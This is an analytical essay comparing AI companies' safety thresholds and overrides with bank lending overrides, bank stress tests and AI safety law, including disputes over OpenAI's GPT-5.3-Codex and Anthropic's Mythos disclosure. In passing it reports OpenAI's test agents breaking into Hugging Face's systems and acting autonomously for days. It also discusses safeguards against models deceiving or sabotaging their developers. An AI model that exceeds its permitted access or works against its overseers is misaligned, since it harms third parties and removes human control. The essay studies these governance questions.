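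The FDIC's examiners also check whether a bank compares the loans it approved as exceptions with its ordinary loans. To make this comparison, the bank has to keep each exception marked in its records, even if the original reason no longer applies. The FDIC says too many overrides are "equivalent to having no cut-off score". But examiners should also be suspicious if a bank has no exceptions, because its policy may be too general to set clear limits.

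Some banks use a band instead of a single cutoff, and send applicants who score within it, for example between 190 and 210 on the bank's own scale, to an analyst. The OCC objected when banks left these cases out of their override figures, and recommended measuring overrides from the top of the band. Otherwise a bank could report fewer overrides by widening the band. A bank can also take on more risk without overrides, for instance by advertising to more people who barely pass. The FDIC's examiners therefore review the bank's dated log of changes to its lending standards.

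A bank can learn more from low-side overrides (approving applicants who score below the cutoff) than from high-side overrides (refusing applicants who score above it), because it only finds out whether people repay if it lends to them.

Overrides also create opportunities for discrimination. The OCC reasoned that if a bank decides by score alone, applicants with different scores are not in the same position, so the bank can treat them differently. When overrides are allowed, a loan officer might ask a white applicant with a score of 610 about savings and approve the loan, but refuse a Black applicant with 612 without asking. OCC examiners looked for such cases by comparing applicants approved through overrides with refused applicants from protected groups who had similar scores. A bank could explain the difference if it had asked everyone about savings and recorded the answers, but would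 struggle to if its records mentioned only a gut feeling.

The OCC withdrew the 1997 guidance on 17 April 2026, when it and two other regulators issued new guidance on banks' use of models (the OCC's *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The OCC said the new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative AI. The withdrawal did not repeal the laws against discrimination in lending.

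### Reasons for a refusal

One of those laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also entitles refused applicants to an explanation. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give the specific main reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

A specific reason gives the applicant something to check. The FDIC describes how a score can be too low because a card issuer has not reported someone's credit limit. The scoring model may then use the person's highest past balance instead, so they appear to be using most of their available credit. An applicant is more likely to discover this mistake if they learn that their balances are too close to their limits than if they learn only that they scored 612.

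Lenders do not have to explain approvals in this way, and a successful applicant has little reason to ask. If the approval was a mistake, the lender will probably find out only when the borrower stops paying.

### Fannie Mae drops its minimum

In the 1990s, Fannie Mae used a credit score of 620 to tell lenders which applicants to examine more closely, but it had no minimum score for the loans it bought. Bubb and Kaufman report that it introduced a minimum in 2008. On 16 November 2025, it removed a minimum of 620 for new loans assessed by its Desktop Underwriter software, which now relies on its own analysis of many risk factors (Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)*, 2025). Freddie Mac had already made a similar change, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff*.

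Bill Pulte, the federal housing finance regulator, called Fannie Mae's removal of the minimum score a "small or nothing deal for underwriting" (MPA's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*). If that is right, Fannie Mae's underwriting software was already making most of the important decisions. The software still rejects some loans, but applicants can no longer look up a minimum score. The new method may well predict defaults better because it uses more information, but outsiders will find it harder to check. OpenAI made a similar trade-off in 2025 when it replaced a fixed limit on a model's risk score after safeguards with a judgment that the safeguards were sufficient.

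### When an AI model passes

An AI company has a similar reason to stop investigating once a model passes, because further tests take time and might delay the release. Anthropic followed up only on the unwelcome answers in its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, much as lenders asked fewer questions about applicants with credit scores above 620.

Bubb and Kaufman's formula suggests that an AI company should be much slower than a lender to stop investigating. A lender can lose roughly the amount of the loan, but a dangerous model could do far more harm than further testing would cost. If the possible loss in the earlier example were a thousand times larger and nothing else changed, a closer look would be worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeded 0.004%, instead of 4%. A company can rarely claim, after a quick test, that the chance is that low.

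AI companies could write down the reason for each override, as careful doctors do, and also count overrides in each direction and record what happened afterwards, as banks do. Without the counts and outcomes, nobody can tell whether the overrides were wise. A company that reports no overrides may be following its thresholds strictly, or its thresholds may be so vague that no decision could contradict them.

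Following up would be much harder for an AI company than for a bank. Keys and colleagues had more than a million loans, and economists still couldn't agree on what caused a difference of a percentage point or less in default rates. An AI company has only a handful of releases to learn from, but it could start with decisions it makes more often. For example, Anthropic exempts some users from its misuse filters, which is similar to a low-side override. It could check whether those users' later behavior fit its reasons for trusting them.

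## What do bank stress tests show about passing a test?

Bank supervisors, like AI companies, want to prevent disasters that are too rare for them to learn much from. A lender can wait two years to see which borrowers repaid, but supervisors need to identify weak banks before a crisis. In a stress test, the supervisor assumes a severe recession, projects each bank's losses and checks whether enough capital would remain. Supervisors have tested large banks this way since 2009, and some banks have needed rescue within months of passing.

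### Capital after an imaginary recession

A bank's capital is roughly what its assets are worth minus what it owes. Losses reduce capital first, so depositors and lenders are safe as long as some capital is left. Supervisors usually measure capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count more than safe ones.

Suppose a bank has capital equal to 12% of its risk-weighted assets, and its supervisor requires at least 4.5% to remain after a severe recession. The supervisor projects that the recession would cause a net loss equal to 5% of those assets. If risk-weighted assets stay constant, the bank ends with 12 − 5 = 7% and passes by 2.5 percentage points. If the supervisor had assumed a deeper recession and projected a loss of 8%, the same bank would have ended with 4% and failed.

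The result therefore depends on the scenario and the model that converts it into losses, as well as on the bank. A supervisor can get a favorable result deliberately by choosing a mild recession, or accidentally by using an outdated model.

### Ten banks out of nineteen

In February 2009, during the financial crisis, American supervisors began testing the country's 19 largest banks, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. More than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists from three federal agencies took part, according to *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* by Bernanke (2009), who chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

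*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) reports that all 19 banks tested had more capital than the law required, but ten fell short in the stress test, by $185 billion in total. The test assumed a recession deeper than forecasters expected, in which the banks would lose 9.1% of their loans in two years, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. The banks estimated their own losses, and the supervisors checked these figures against independent benchmarks before making their own estimates. By the time the supervisors published the results in May, asset sales, restructuring and good earnings had cut the shortfall to $75 billion.

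The ten banks had 30 days to write a plan for raising the money and six months to carry it out. If private investors would not supply it, a bank could apply to the Treasury, which already held $216 billion of preferred shares in the 19 banks. This public money probably made it easier to publish bad results, because without it, news that a bank lacks capital can start a panic.

The supervisors considered only two scenarios and left out some dangers. In the banks' investment portfolios, they looked mainly for borrowers who might not pay, so they gave little weight to government bonds. That omission mattered less in a recession, when interest rates usually fall and these bonds gain value.

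The nine banks that passed gained an official endorsement. The government had an interest in good results because it owned part of the banks, but its supervisors still found ten of the 19 short of capital. *Statement on Stress Test Proposal* (Barr, 2025) credits the exercise with restoring confidence, helping banks raise capital and getting them to lend again. Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, strongly supports stress tests, and the effect of the test is hard to separate from that of the public money. But the result clearly changed what the ten banks had to do.

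### The European passes of 2010 and 2011

In July 2010, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) published stress test results for 91 banks. Only seven failed, and together they needed €3.5 billion in capital. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) describes a mild recession scenario, in which EU output stayed flat in 2010 and fell 0.4% in 2011, compared with an actual fall of 4.2% in 2009.

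CEBS also used a weaker measure of capital. It required banks to keep a 6% ratio of Tier 1 capital, a broad category. The American supervisors had required this too, but they also set a separate minimum for common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Almost all of the shortfall they found came from the common equity requirement.

CEBS did not directly test liquidity, meaning whether a bank could get enough cash to keep paying its debts. It lowered the value of government bonds only if banks held them for trading. It also counted government support, which 38 of the banks relied on (CEBS, 2010).

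Allied Irish Banks passed its stress test with €352 million to spare, The Irish Times reported. But RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, noted that the result assumed the bank would raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year, about 21 times the margin by which it passed. Shareholders gained from the pass, as the bank's shares rose by as much as 5.4% after the results. Officials could use the results too, and Spain's central bank said they confirmed that the country's banking system "is sound", according to Cayman Compass' *Seven EU banks fail stress test*.

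The Irish banking industry collapsed later that year. In the next test, supervisors used three Irish banks' balance sheets from the end of 2010 and projected that a recession would leave the banks with capital of −0.1%. New capital raised in early 2011 lifted the projected figure to 9.8%.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which replaced CEBS, ran the 2011 test with a better measure of capital and a pass mark of 5%. It let banks count capital they raised by the end of April, and they raised about €50 billion, some of it from governments. The EBA's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) found that this cut the number of failures from 20 to eight. The prospect of the test therefore did some good before anyone saw a result, much as Anthropic built its level 3 safeguards before it knew whether Claude Opus 4 needed them.

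But the European Banking Authority (EBA) did not test for a government default, in line with the EU's commitment to prevent any member state from defaulting. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank with €3.4 billion at risk in Greece, passed easily. The EBA's *Results of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test under the adverse scenario* shows Dexia's capital ratio falling from 12.1% to 10.4%, still more than twice the pass mark.

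Dexia nearly collapsed less than 12 weeks later. Other banks would no longer lend it enough to keep operating, according to the Mail & Guardian's *And the first bailout goes to … Dexia* (2011). Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian arm for €4 billion, and three governments guaranteed €90 billion of Dexia's financing.

The European Commission replied that the market for government debt had worsened since July, as Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reports. This is a weak defence, because a stress test should allow for worsening conditions. The EBA's chairman, Andrea Enria, admitted that the test had failed to reassure markets, "especially due to the treatment of sovereign exposures". One member of the European Parliament complained that the EBA had assumed a 15% loss on Greek debt when markets pointed to 50%, according to City A.M.'s *Regulator admits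 bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*.

The EBA had warned in its July report that a worse debt crisis could make it hard for banks to borrow, but the pass mark did not reflect this risk. The omission benefited Dexia. It also benefited governments, which could avoid publishing how a default would affect their banks. In October, EU leaders agreed to require capital of 9%, plus a buffer that reflected the market price of government debt (National Bank of Belgium's *Capital buffer exercise 2011*).

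### An old model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

American supervisors had made a similar mistake before the 2008 crisis. From 2002 to 2008, the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used a stress test to help set their capital requirements. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The failure of supervisory stress testing*, call it "a spectacular failure". They studied the part of the model that predicted how 30-year fixed-rate mortgages would perform, and found two main problems. The regulator never updated the model or its parameters during those years, and it assumed too small a fall in house prices.

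The regulator therefore left out both a severe housing crash and any evidence about borrowers from newer loans. The government had to take control of both companies in September 2008. Until then, shareholders had gained from the lenient test, because a company that needs less capital can earn a higher return on it. Frame (2004) had warned in *Competition for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac?* that taxpayers could suffer if the companies took greater risks.

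An AI evaluation can go out of date even faster, as Active Site's laboratory trial did.

### From a pass mark to a sliding scale

In 2020 the Federal Reserve stopped treating the test as a pass or fail and began using it to set a stress capital buffer, an extra capital requirement roughly equal to the fall in capital it projects for the bank. According to Particle News, each bank needs capital of at least 4.5%, plus a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5%, plus a surcharge if it is among the largest. The table applies this rule to the earlier bank with capital of 12%, ignoring the surcharge and an adjustment for dividends.

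| Projected loss | Capital left after the recession | Result with a 4.5% pass mark | Capital required under the sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | Pass | 7% |
| 5% | 7% | Pass | 9.5% |
| 7.4% | 4.6% | Pass | 11.9% |
| 7.6% | 4.4% | Fail | 12.1% |

With a pass mark, a bank near the line has a strong reason to reduce its projected loss from 7.6% to 7.4%, by improving its business or by manipulating the test. A bank with a projected loss of 5% would pass without a similar reduction. Under the sliding scale, the reduction would lower either bank's capital requirement by 0.2 percentage points, or $2 billion for a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets.

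Under the sliding scale, a bank that falls slightly short of its requirement faces small limits on its dividends and bonuses, which tighten as the shortfall grows. Supervisors may also find it easier to raise a bank's requirement slightly than to declare that it has failed. But almost every bank now has a reason to reduce its projected loss, whereas before, the size of the loss mattered most to banks near the pass mark. A bank with a projected loss below 2.5% gets the minimum buffer regardless of the exact result.

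A sliding scale for AI would ease the pressure Karnofsky felt at Anthropic not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, if companies could strengthen their safeguards in small steps. They can do this with filters and access limits, but it is harder to see how they could do it with protection against theft by governments.

### Should banks see the model?

Until 2018 the Federal Reserve described its stress-test models only in broad terms. From 2019 it disclosed more about certain equations and variables, but not everything (Duke University, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, 2020).

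*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) uses economic theory to show that revealing a stress test's model and keeping it secret both have drawbacks. Suppose the Federal Reserve's model predicts that a certain kind of loan would lose 2% in a recession, when it would really lose 6%. A bank that can see the model will make more of these loans, because it needs too little capital for them. But if the model is secret, banks may avoid useful lending, for instance to small businesses, because they fear the model predicts large losses on it. The regulator could solve this by making the test easier, but the paper shows that revealing some of the model may still be better, for example if capital shortfalls would not do much harm.

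Supporters of openness also want outsiders to be able to find mistakes. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec objects that nobody can independently check a confidential model, and that an inaccurate model can lead banks to use their resources badly. Guynn argues that secrecy threatens the Federal Reserve's legitimacy and should be allowed only for narrow reasons, such as preventing a panic.

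Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, doubts that public comment would correct mistakes in the Federal Reserve's model evenly. He calls it a "one-way ratchet" because banks would object to whatever raised their capital requirements and ignore places where the model underestimated danger. Banks might also make themselves look safer just for the test, and rely on the Federal Reserve's model instead of studying their own risks. If publishing the model went badly, the Federal Reserve could not make it secret again.

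The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test gives Barr some support. According to Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013), in *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, the regulator had fully disclosed the test, and it still failed. Disclosure may not have caused the failure, but it did not prevent it. The two companies also had little reason to complain that the test was too easy.

Unlike banks, AI companies usually write or choose their own tests. A bank can't easily game a stress-test model that its supervisor keeps secret, but an AI company knows what is in its own secret evaluations, and outsiders can't check them. Secrecy can keep the answers out of training data and dangerous information away from the public, but it doesn't stop the company from choosing a convenient test.

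### The Federal Reserve's reforms

The Federal Reserve announced in December 2024 that it would revise its stress test, and banking groups sued that month for more transparency. In 2025 it proposed to publish its models and average each bank's results over two years. Its staff expected the model and scenario changes not to materially change overall capital requirements (Federal Reserve (2025)). Barr calculated that three of the revised models would have raised projected capital by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. Changes to a fourth model, which predicts revenue, were supposed to offset much of this. Barr did not expect the offset to last, because that model would rely partly on the industry's own estimates.

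In February 2026, the Federal Reserve froze banks' capital buffers until 2027 so that it could consider public comments on its stress test models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that this left the buffers at "outdated levels". FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that another governor, Lisa Cook, saw an advantage in the freeze. The Federal Reserve had published its proposed scenarios early, but banks had less reason to adjust their balance sheets for a test that would not affect their buffers.

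The Federal Reserve still ran the test in June. All 32 banks stayed above the minimums, and their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2% despite projected losses of $708 billion (Federal Reserve (2026)). *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* reports that this was the smallest fall since the 2020 reform (Campbell (2026)). Supervisors and investors may have learned something, but no result could have changed a bank's buffer that year.

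The Federal Reserve approved the reforms on 30 September by six votes to one, with Barr opposed. Each year it will invite comments on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. Bao adds in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that averaging will begin in 2028 and that the Federal Reserve expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements.

If a bank's projected loss rose from 3% one year to 7% the next, its buffer would be 5% under the new rule instead of 7%. The bank would have a steadier target but less capital than the latest test indicated. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reports that Governor Adriana Kugler, who voted for the proposal in 2025, raised a similar concern about outdated information.

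According to the law firm Orrick (2025), Barr would prefer to stop using the test to set capital requirements, so that supervisors could vary it freely and use it to look for weaknesses. Banks would have less to gain from gaming such a test, but supervisors would need another way to make a weak bank raise capital.

### What a credible AI test would need

Someone outside the company has to run the test or at least redo the important parts. In 2009, American supervisors estimated the banks' losses themselves and could require the banks to act. The EBA relied partly on national supervisors and the banks' own processes, and it would not contradict the EU's promise about defaults. An examiner for AI would therefore need to be independent of both the company and any government that wants its national company to succeed.

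The scenario should also be severe enough that some models could fail. The examiner should be able to describe a plausible model that would fail, and ideally show that the test catches a model already known to have the dangerous ability. The examiner doesn't need to fail a fixed share of models, since all of them might be safe. A severe scenario for AI would include a skilled and persistent attacker, the best available tools and a version of the model that does not refuse.

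A severe test can still miss a danger if it covers the wrong situation. Dexia had plenty of capital on paper but could not borrow enough. OpenAI's safeguard requirement for High models similarly applied to release but not to the testing that led to the Hugging Face breach.

A remedy for failure should be ready before the test results arrive. The American banks had a deadline and a specific amount to raise, and they could turn to the Treasury. AI companies have had a similar remedy when they built filters in advance or could limit a model to trusted users. If adequate safeguards were still years away, an examiner could offer the company little except a long delay.

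Capital is also much easier to measure than dangerous capability. Accountants measure it in money under shared rules, so a supervisor can tell a bank how many billions it needs. There is no comparable unit for how far a model exceeds a biological weapons threshold, or how much stronger its filters must be to compensate. But precise measurement would not be enough. Supervisors projected Dexia's capital to a tenth of a percentage point, and the bank still needed rescue within three months.

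## Who has to justify departing from a threshold, and who bears the loss?

An AI company produces most of the evidence about its model that it needs to act on a threshold, and it writes most of the explanations required when it departs from what the threshold prescribes. When it is too lax, much of the loss falls on people who had no part in the decision.

The burden of justification is the duty to produce evidence or reasons, and it falls on whoever would lose if nobody produced any. A company has the burden if it can't release a model until it has shown that its safeguards work, but the burden moves to critics if the company can release the model unless they show that the model is dangerous.

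### Evidence, explanations and losses

| | Producing evidence | Explaining an override | Bearing the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Examines the patient and relies on trials that others ran | Records reasons that an expert can dispute in court | The patient is hurt, and the doctor's insurer pays if the care was negligent |
| Lender | Compares its cutoff with what past borrowers repaid | Records reasons for examiners and gives refused applicants the main ones | The lender loses the money, unless it has sold the loan |
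| Bank | Gives data to a supervisor, who projects the losses | Cannot override the result, and has to raise capital or limit dividends | Shareholders lose first, then taxpayers if the government rescues the bank |
| AI company | Chooses and runs most of the tests | Answers mainly to its own executives and board | The company loses revenue if it is too cautious, and outsiders suffer most of the harm if it is too lax |

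An AI company mostly defends its reasons to itself, while a doctor, lender or bank may have to defend theirs to an outsider with some power over them. OpenAI's framework formally requires the company to justify releasing a model past a threshold, because its Safety Advisory Group must be confident in the safeguards before it recommends release. But OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so an adviser who wants a long delay has to show that nothing milder would work.

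### Caution costs the company, laxity costs others

OpenAI says its stricter security for training and testing caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Outsiders seldom challenge this kind of caution. Customers may complain about a filter or a late release, but a security researcher whose legitimate request is blocked has no legal right to the reasons, unlike a borrower who is refused a loan. Similarly, Anthropic's policy requires reasons for going ahead with a model but not for holding one back.

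When a developer is too lax, people outside the company can bear the loss. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to OpenAI's safety framework or helped decide how securely OpenAI should run its tests. A letter from several states (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated.

This split can distort a decision. In the earlier example, safeguards cost 1 unit and prevented 50 units of harm if the model was dangerous, so they were worthwhile above a 2% chance of danger. Suppose the company pays the whole cost but would suffer only a tenth of the harm. The safeguards would then prevent only 5 units of loss to the company, so they would be worthwhile to it only above a 20% chance of danger. Between 2% and 20%, the company would do better by skipping safeguards that are worthwhile for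 society.

Making the company pay for all the harm would bring its threshold back to 2%, at least if it could afford to pay. But a catastrophe might cost more than the company is worth, and a court might be unable to trace the harm to a particular model. Companies have other reasons to be careful, since an attack that used their model would damage their reputation and could bring strict regulation, and their executives would have to live through a pandemic too. The share of the harm a company would bear is therefore hard to estimate, but it is unlikely to bear all of it.

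A company can also benefit from caution if its competitors have to take the same precautions. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller ones, but added that the protections might still be necessary.

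### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI and Anthropic both take competitors into account, but they assign the burden of proof differently. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a competitor only if it can "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has released a model past a High or Critical threshold without comparable protections. It must also announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and share information showing that its remaining safeguards are still stronger than the competitor's.

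This limits how far OpenAI can go, but it lets the least careful developer set the minimum standard. Suppose a rival's filters stop 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95%. OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stopped only 60% and still be more protective than the rival. It would also have to argue that attackers who got past its weaker filters could have done as much harm with the rival's model, which is plausible only if the two models are about equally capable.

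A competitor's conduct can also influence OpenAI outside this procedure. When the advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. A careless rival could therefore make a new OpenAI model's safeguards look adequate without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements, and OpenAI might never have to announce an adjustment.

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy lists the situations in which competitors' conduct would require Anthropic to be stricter. All of Anthropic's promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated AI research.

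- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.
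- If a competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic has no duty to delay here if nobody can show what competitors are doing. Companies keep their unreleased models and security secret, so "clear evidence" may be hard to get. Anthropic says it might pause in other circumstances but does not promise to.

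If Anthropic relies on competitors' risks to justify going ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high, its published risk report must also compare its models and protections with those of relevant competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements are substantial, but Anthropic decides whether the argument played a "major role", and so whether its board and outside trustees must give approval.

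### What the law punishes

California's SB 53 lets companies define their own thresholds but requires them to follow the resulting framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

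The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The safety chapter of its code of practice is a voluntary way to meet them, and a company that does not sign has to show compliance by other means.

| | Who sets the threshold? | Can a company be punished for breaking its own framework? | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company | Yes | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
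| New York's RAISE Act | The company | Yes | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| EU code, safety chapter | The company, within the code's requirements | Only indirectly, if the breach shows that it failed its duties under the AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

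California's full requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company of that size earns the maximum fine of $1 million in less than 18 hours, so one fine would not deter it from releasing a valuable model early. Legislators had considered a maximum of $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. In the EU, a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

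SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company may change its framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not give the state power to reject a threshold for being too high.

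Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the Hugging Face breach. Part of the reason is that losing control of a model counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury, and property damage from a single incident counts as catastrophic only if it exceeds $1 billion. A company can therefore let its model break into another business without the incident meeting either definition.

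### Do penalties reward vague promises?

If a company can be fined for breaking a promise but not for failing to make one, it has a reason to promise less or to word its promises so loosely that nobody can prove it broke them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written separate documents to comply with the law, so this argument can be tested.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to satisfy "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU, and said that its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development at its Critical threshold for cyberattack. The new framework's top tier for cyberattack uses almost the same words, but it lets OpenAI continue development if the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels", which it does not quantify.

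This only partly fits the argument. OpenAI's standard for safeguards was already vague before SB 53 became law. The legal document is also broader than the Preparedness Framework in some ways. It adds tiers for losing control of a model, and it covers harms that kill more than 50 people, while the Preparedness Framework covers harms that kill thousands. OpenAI did not drop its stricter promise either. In August, three months after publishing the legal document, it used the Preparedness Framework when it paused work on Astra.

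Anthropic also separates its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy from its legal obligations. In the policy, Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's definitions and other legal requirements in "separate compliance frameworks". A company can therefore break its voluntary policy without breaking the law.

The separation may not fully protect a company. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and a prosecutor could argue that the voluntary policies fit that definition. A company that publicly promised to halt development while secretly ignoring the promise might also violate the ban on misleading statements. So far, penalties seem to have encouraged companies to put their more ambitious promises in documents that are harder to enforce, rather than abandon those promises. Legislators could respond by requiring the legal document to specify what the company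 will do at each threshold.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI had treated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity but had apparently not applied the required misalignment safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

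OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this in indirect tests, and that its own experts agreed. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

The framework's text offers some support to each side. It requires misalignment safeguards for High cybersecurity models in "large-scale internal deployment" and sets no condition about autonomy. But the adjacent description of the danger refers to a model with both cybersecurity and autonomy capabilities. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the text ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That objection is persuasive because OpenAI wrote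 the framework and chose the reading that required less of the company.

OpenAI also treated its doubts about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity but would treat it as High as a precaution. It did not take the same precaution with autonomy, although it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public tests of autonomous work.

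An outsider could not have proved the breach from published documents. Proving it would have required knowing how widely OpenAI used the model internally, which safeguards it applied there, and how autonomous the model was. OpenAI's staff knew at least the first two, and California's attorney general might have been able to demand the records. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

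The dispute returned after the Hugging Face breach in July, when OpenAI's models reportedly acted on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that the models clearly had long-range autonomy. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had reached the Critical threshold (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office was still asking how OpenAI had classified them, on what date and by whom.

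### The late discussion of Mythos

The other dispute concerns what Anthropic had to publish about Claude Mythos Preview, and when. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a forum post, cites two rules in the policy then in force. The first required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. The second required one within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a model it was using internally posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

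Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February and published its discussion on 7 April, 42 days later. That day it also announced that it was giving the model to more than 40 organisations, but some of its main partners had already been using it "for several weeks". The post argues that if giving these organisations access was a public deployment, so was the partners' earlier access.

The policy did not define public deployment. Rohin, a commenter who does not work at Anthropic, thought the term naturally meant that ordinary members of the public could use the model, which they could not. Other commenters answered that Anthropic itself had cited the rule about releases to explain why it was publishing the discussion. Anthropic was probably late under their reading, but under Rohin's it had not yet been required to publish anything.

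The post's claim about the 30-day rule is more tentative. The 30 days ran from the day Anthropic determined that the model posed significant additional risks, and the policy set no deadline for that determination. Anthropic later judged the risk of the model acting against its developers' intentions to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not count as significant. The policy in force since July also sets no deadline for the determination, and still does not define public deployment.

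SB 53 is clearer on this point. It counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and it requires a report no later than deployment. The deadline therefore depends on when and why the partners received access. The partners could have said when they received it, but only people at Anthropic could have shown when the company determined that the risk was significant, or whether it had put off deciding.

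The post's author considers this mostly "nitpicking" and doubts that the delay made a catastrophe more likely. That seems fair, but publishing on time is one of the easiest promises to check. If outsiders can't tell whether a company kept that promise, they have little chance of telling whether its safeguards were sufficient.

### Employees as witnesses

Employees are often the only people who could show that a company broke its policy. Any OpenAI employee can report a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate reports and correct violations it confirms. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, though access to sensitive information is limited.

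Anthropic accepts anonymous complaints and lets staff choose between recipients, including an executive who does not report to the official in charge of the policy. If the complaint is about that official, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates, which cover even complaints the company could not confirm. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, and gives at least 200 employees its unredacted risk reports. Those employees can compare the public version with the full one, but they need to know enough about the underlying work to spot an error.

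SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers or violations. A whistleblower who suffers retaliation can sue, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. But legislators removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, and Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that other late changes also narrowed who qualifies. Companies use outside specialists to test dangerous capabilities, so a contractor might see a bad result before anyone else and have less protection than an employee for reporting it.

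The public may learn little even when the system works. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and starting in 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymised, combined information about them. Confidentiality makes it safer to come forward, but it may also keep a company's critics from finding out that an employee confirmed their suspicions.

### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

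People who might suffer from a dangerous model have few ways to object before it harms them. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under a different law in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models.

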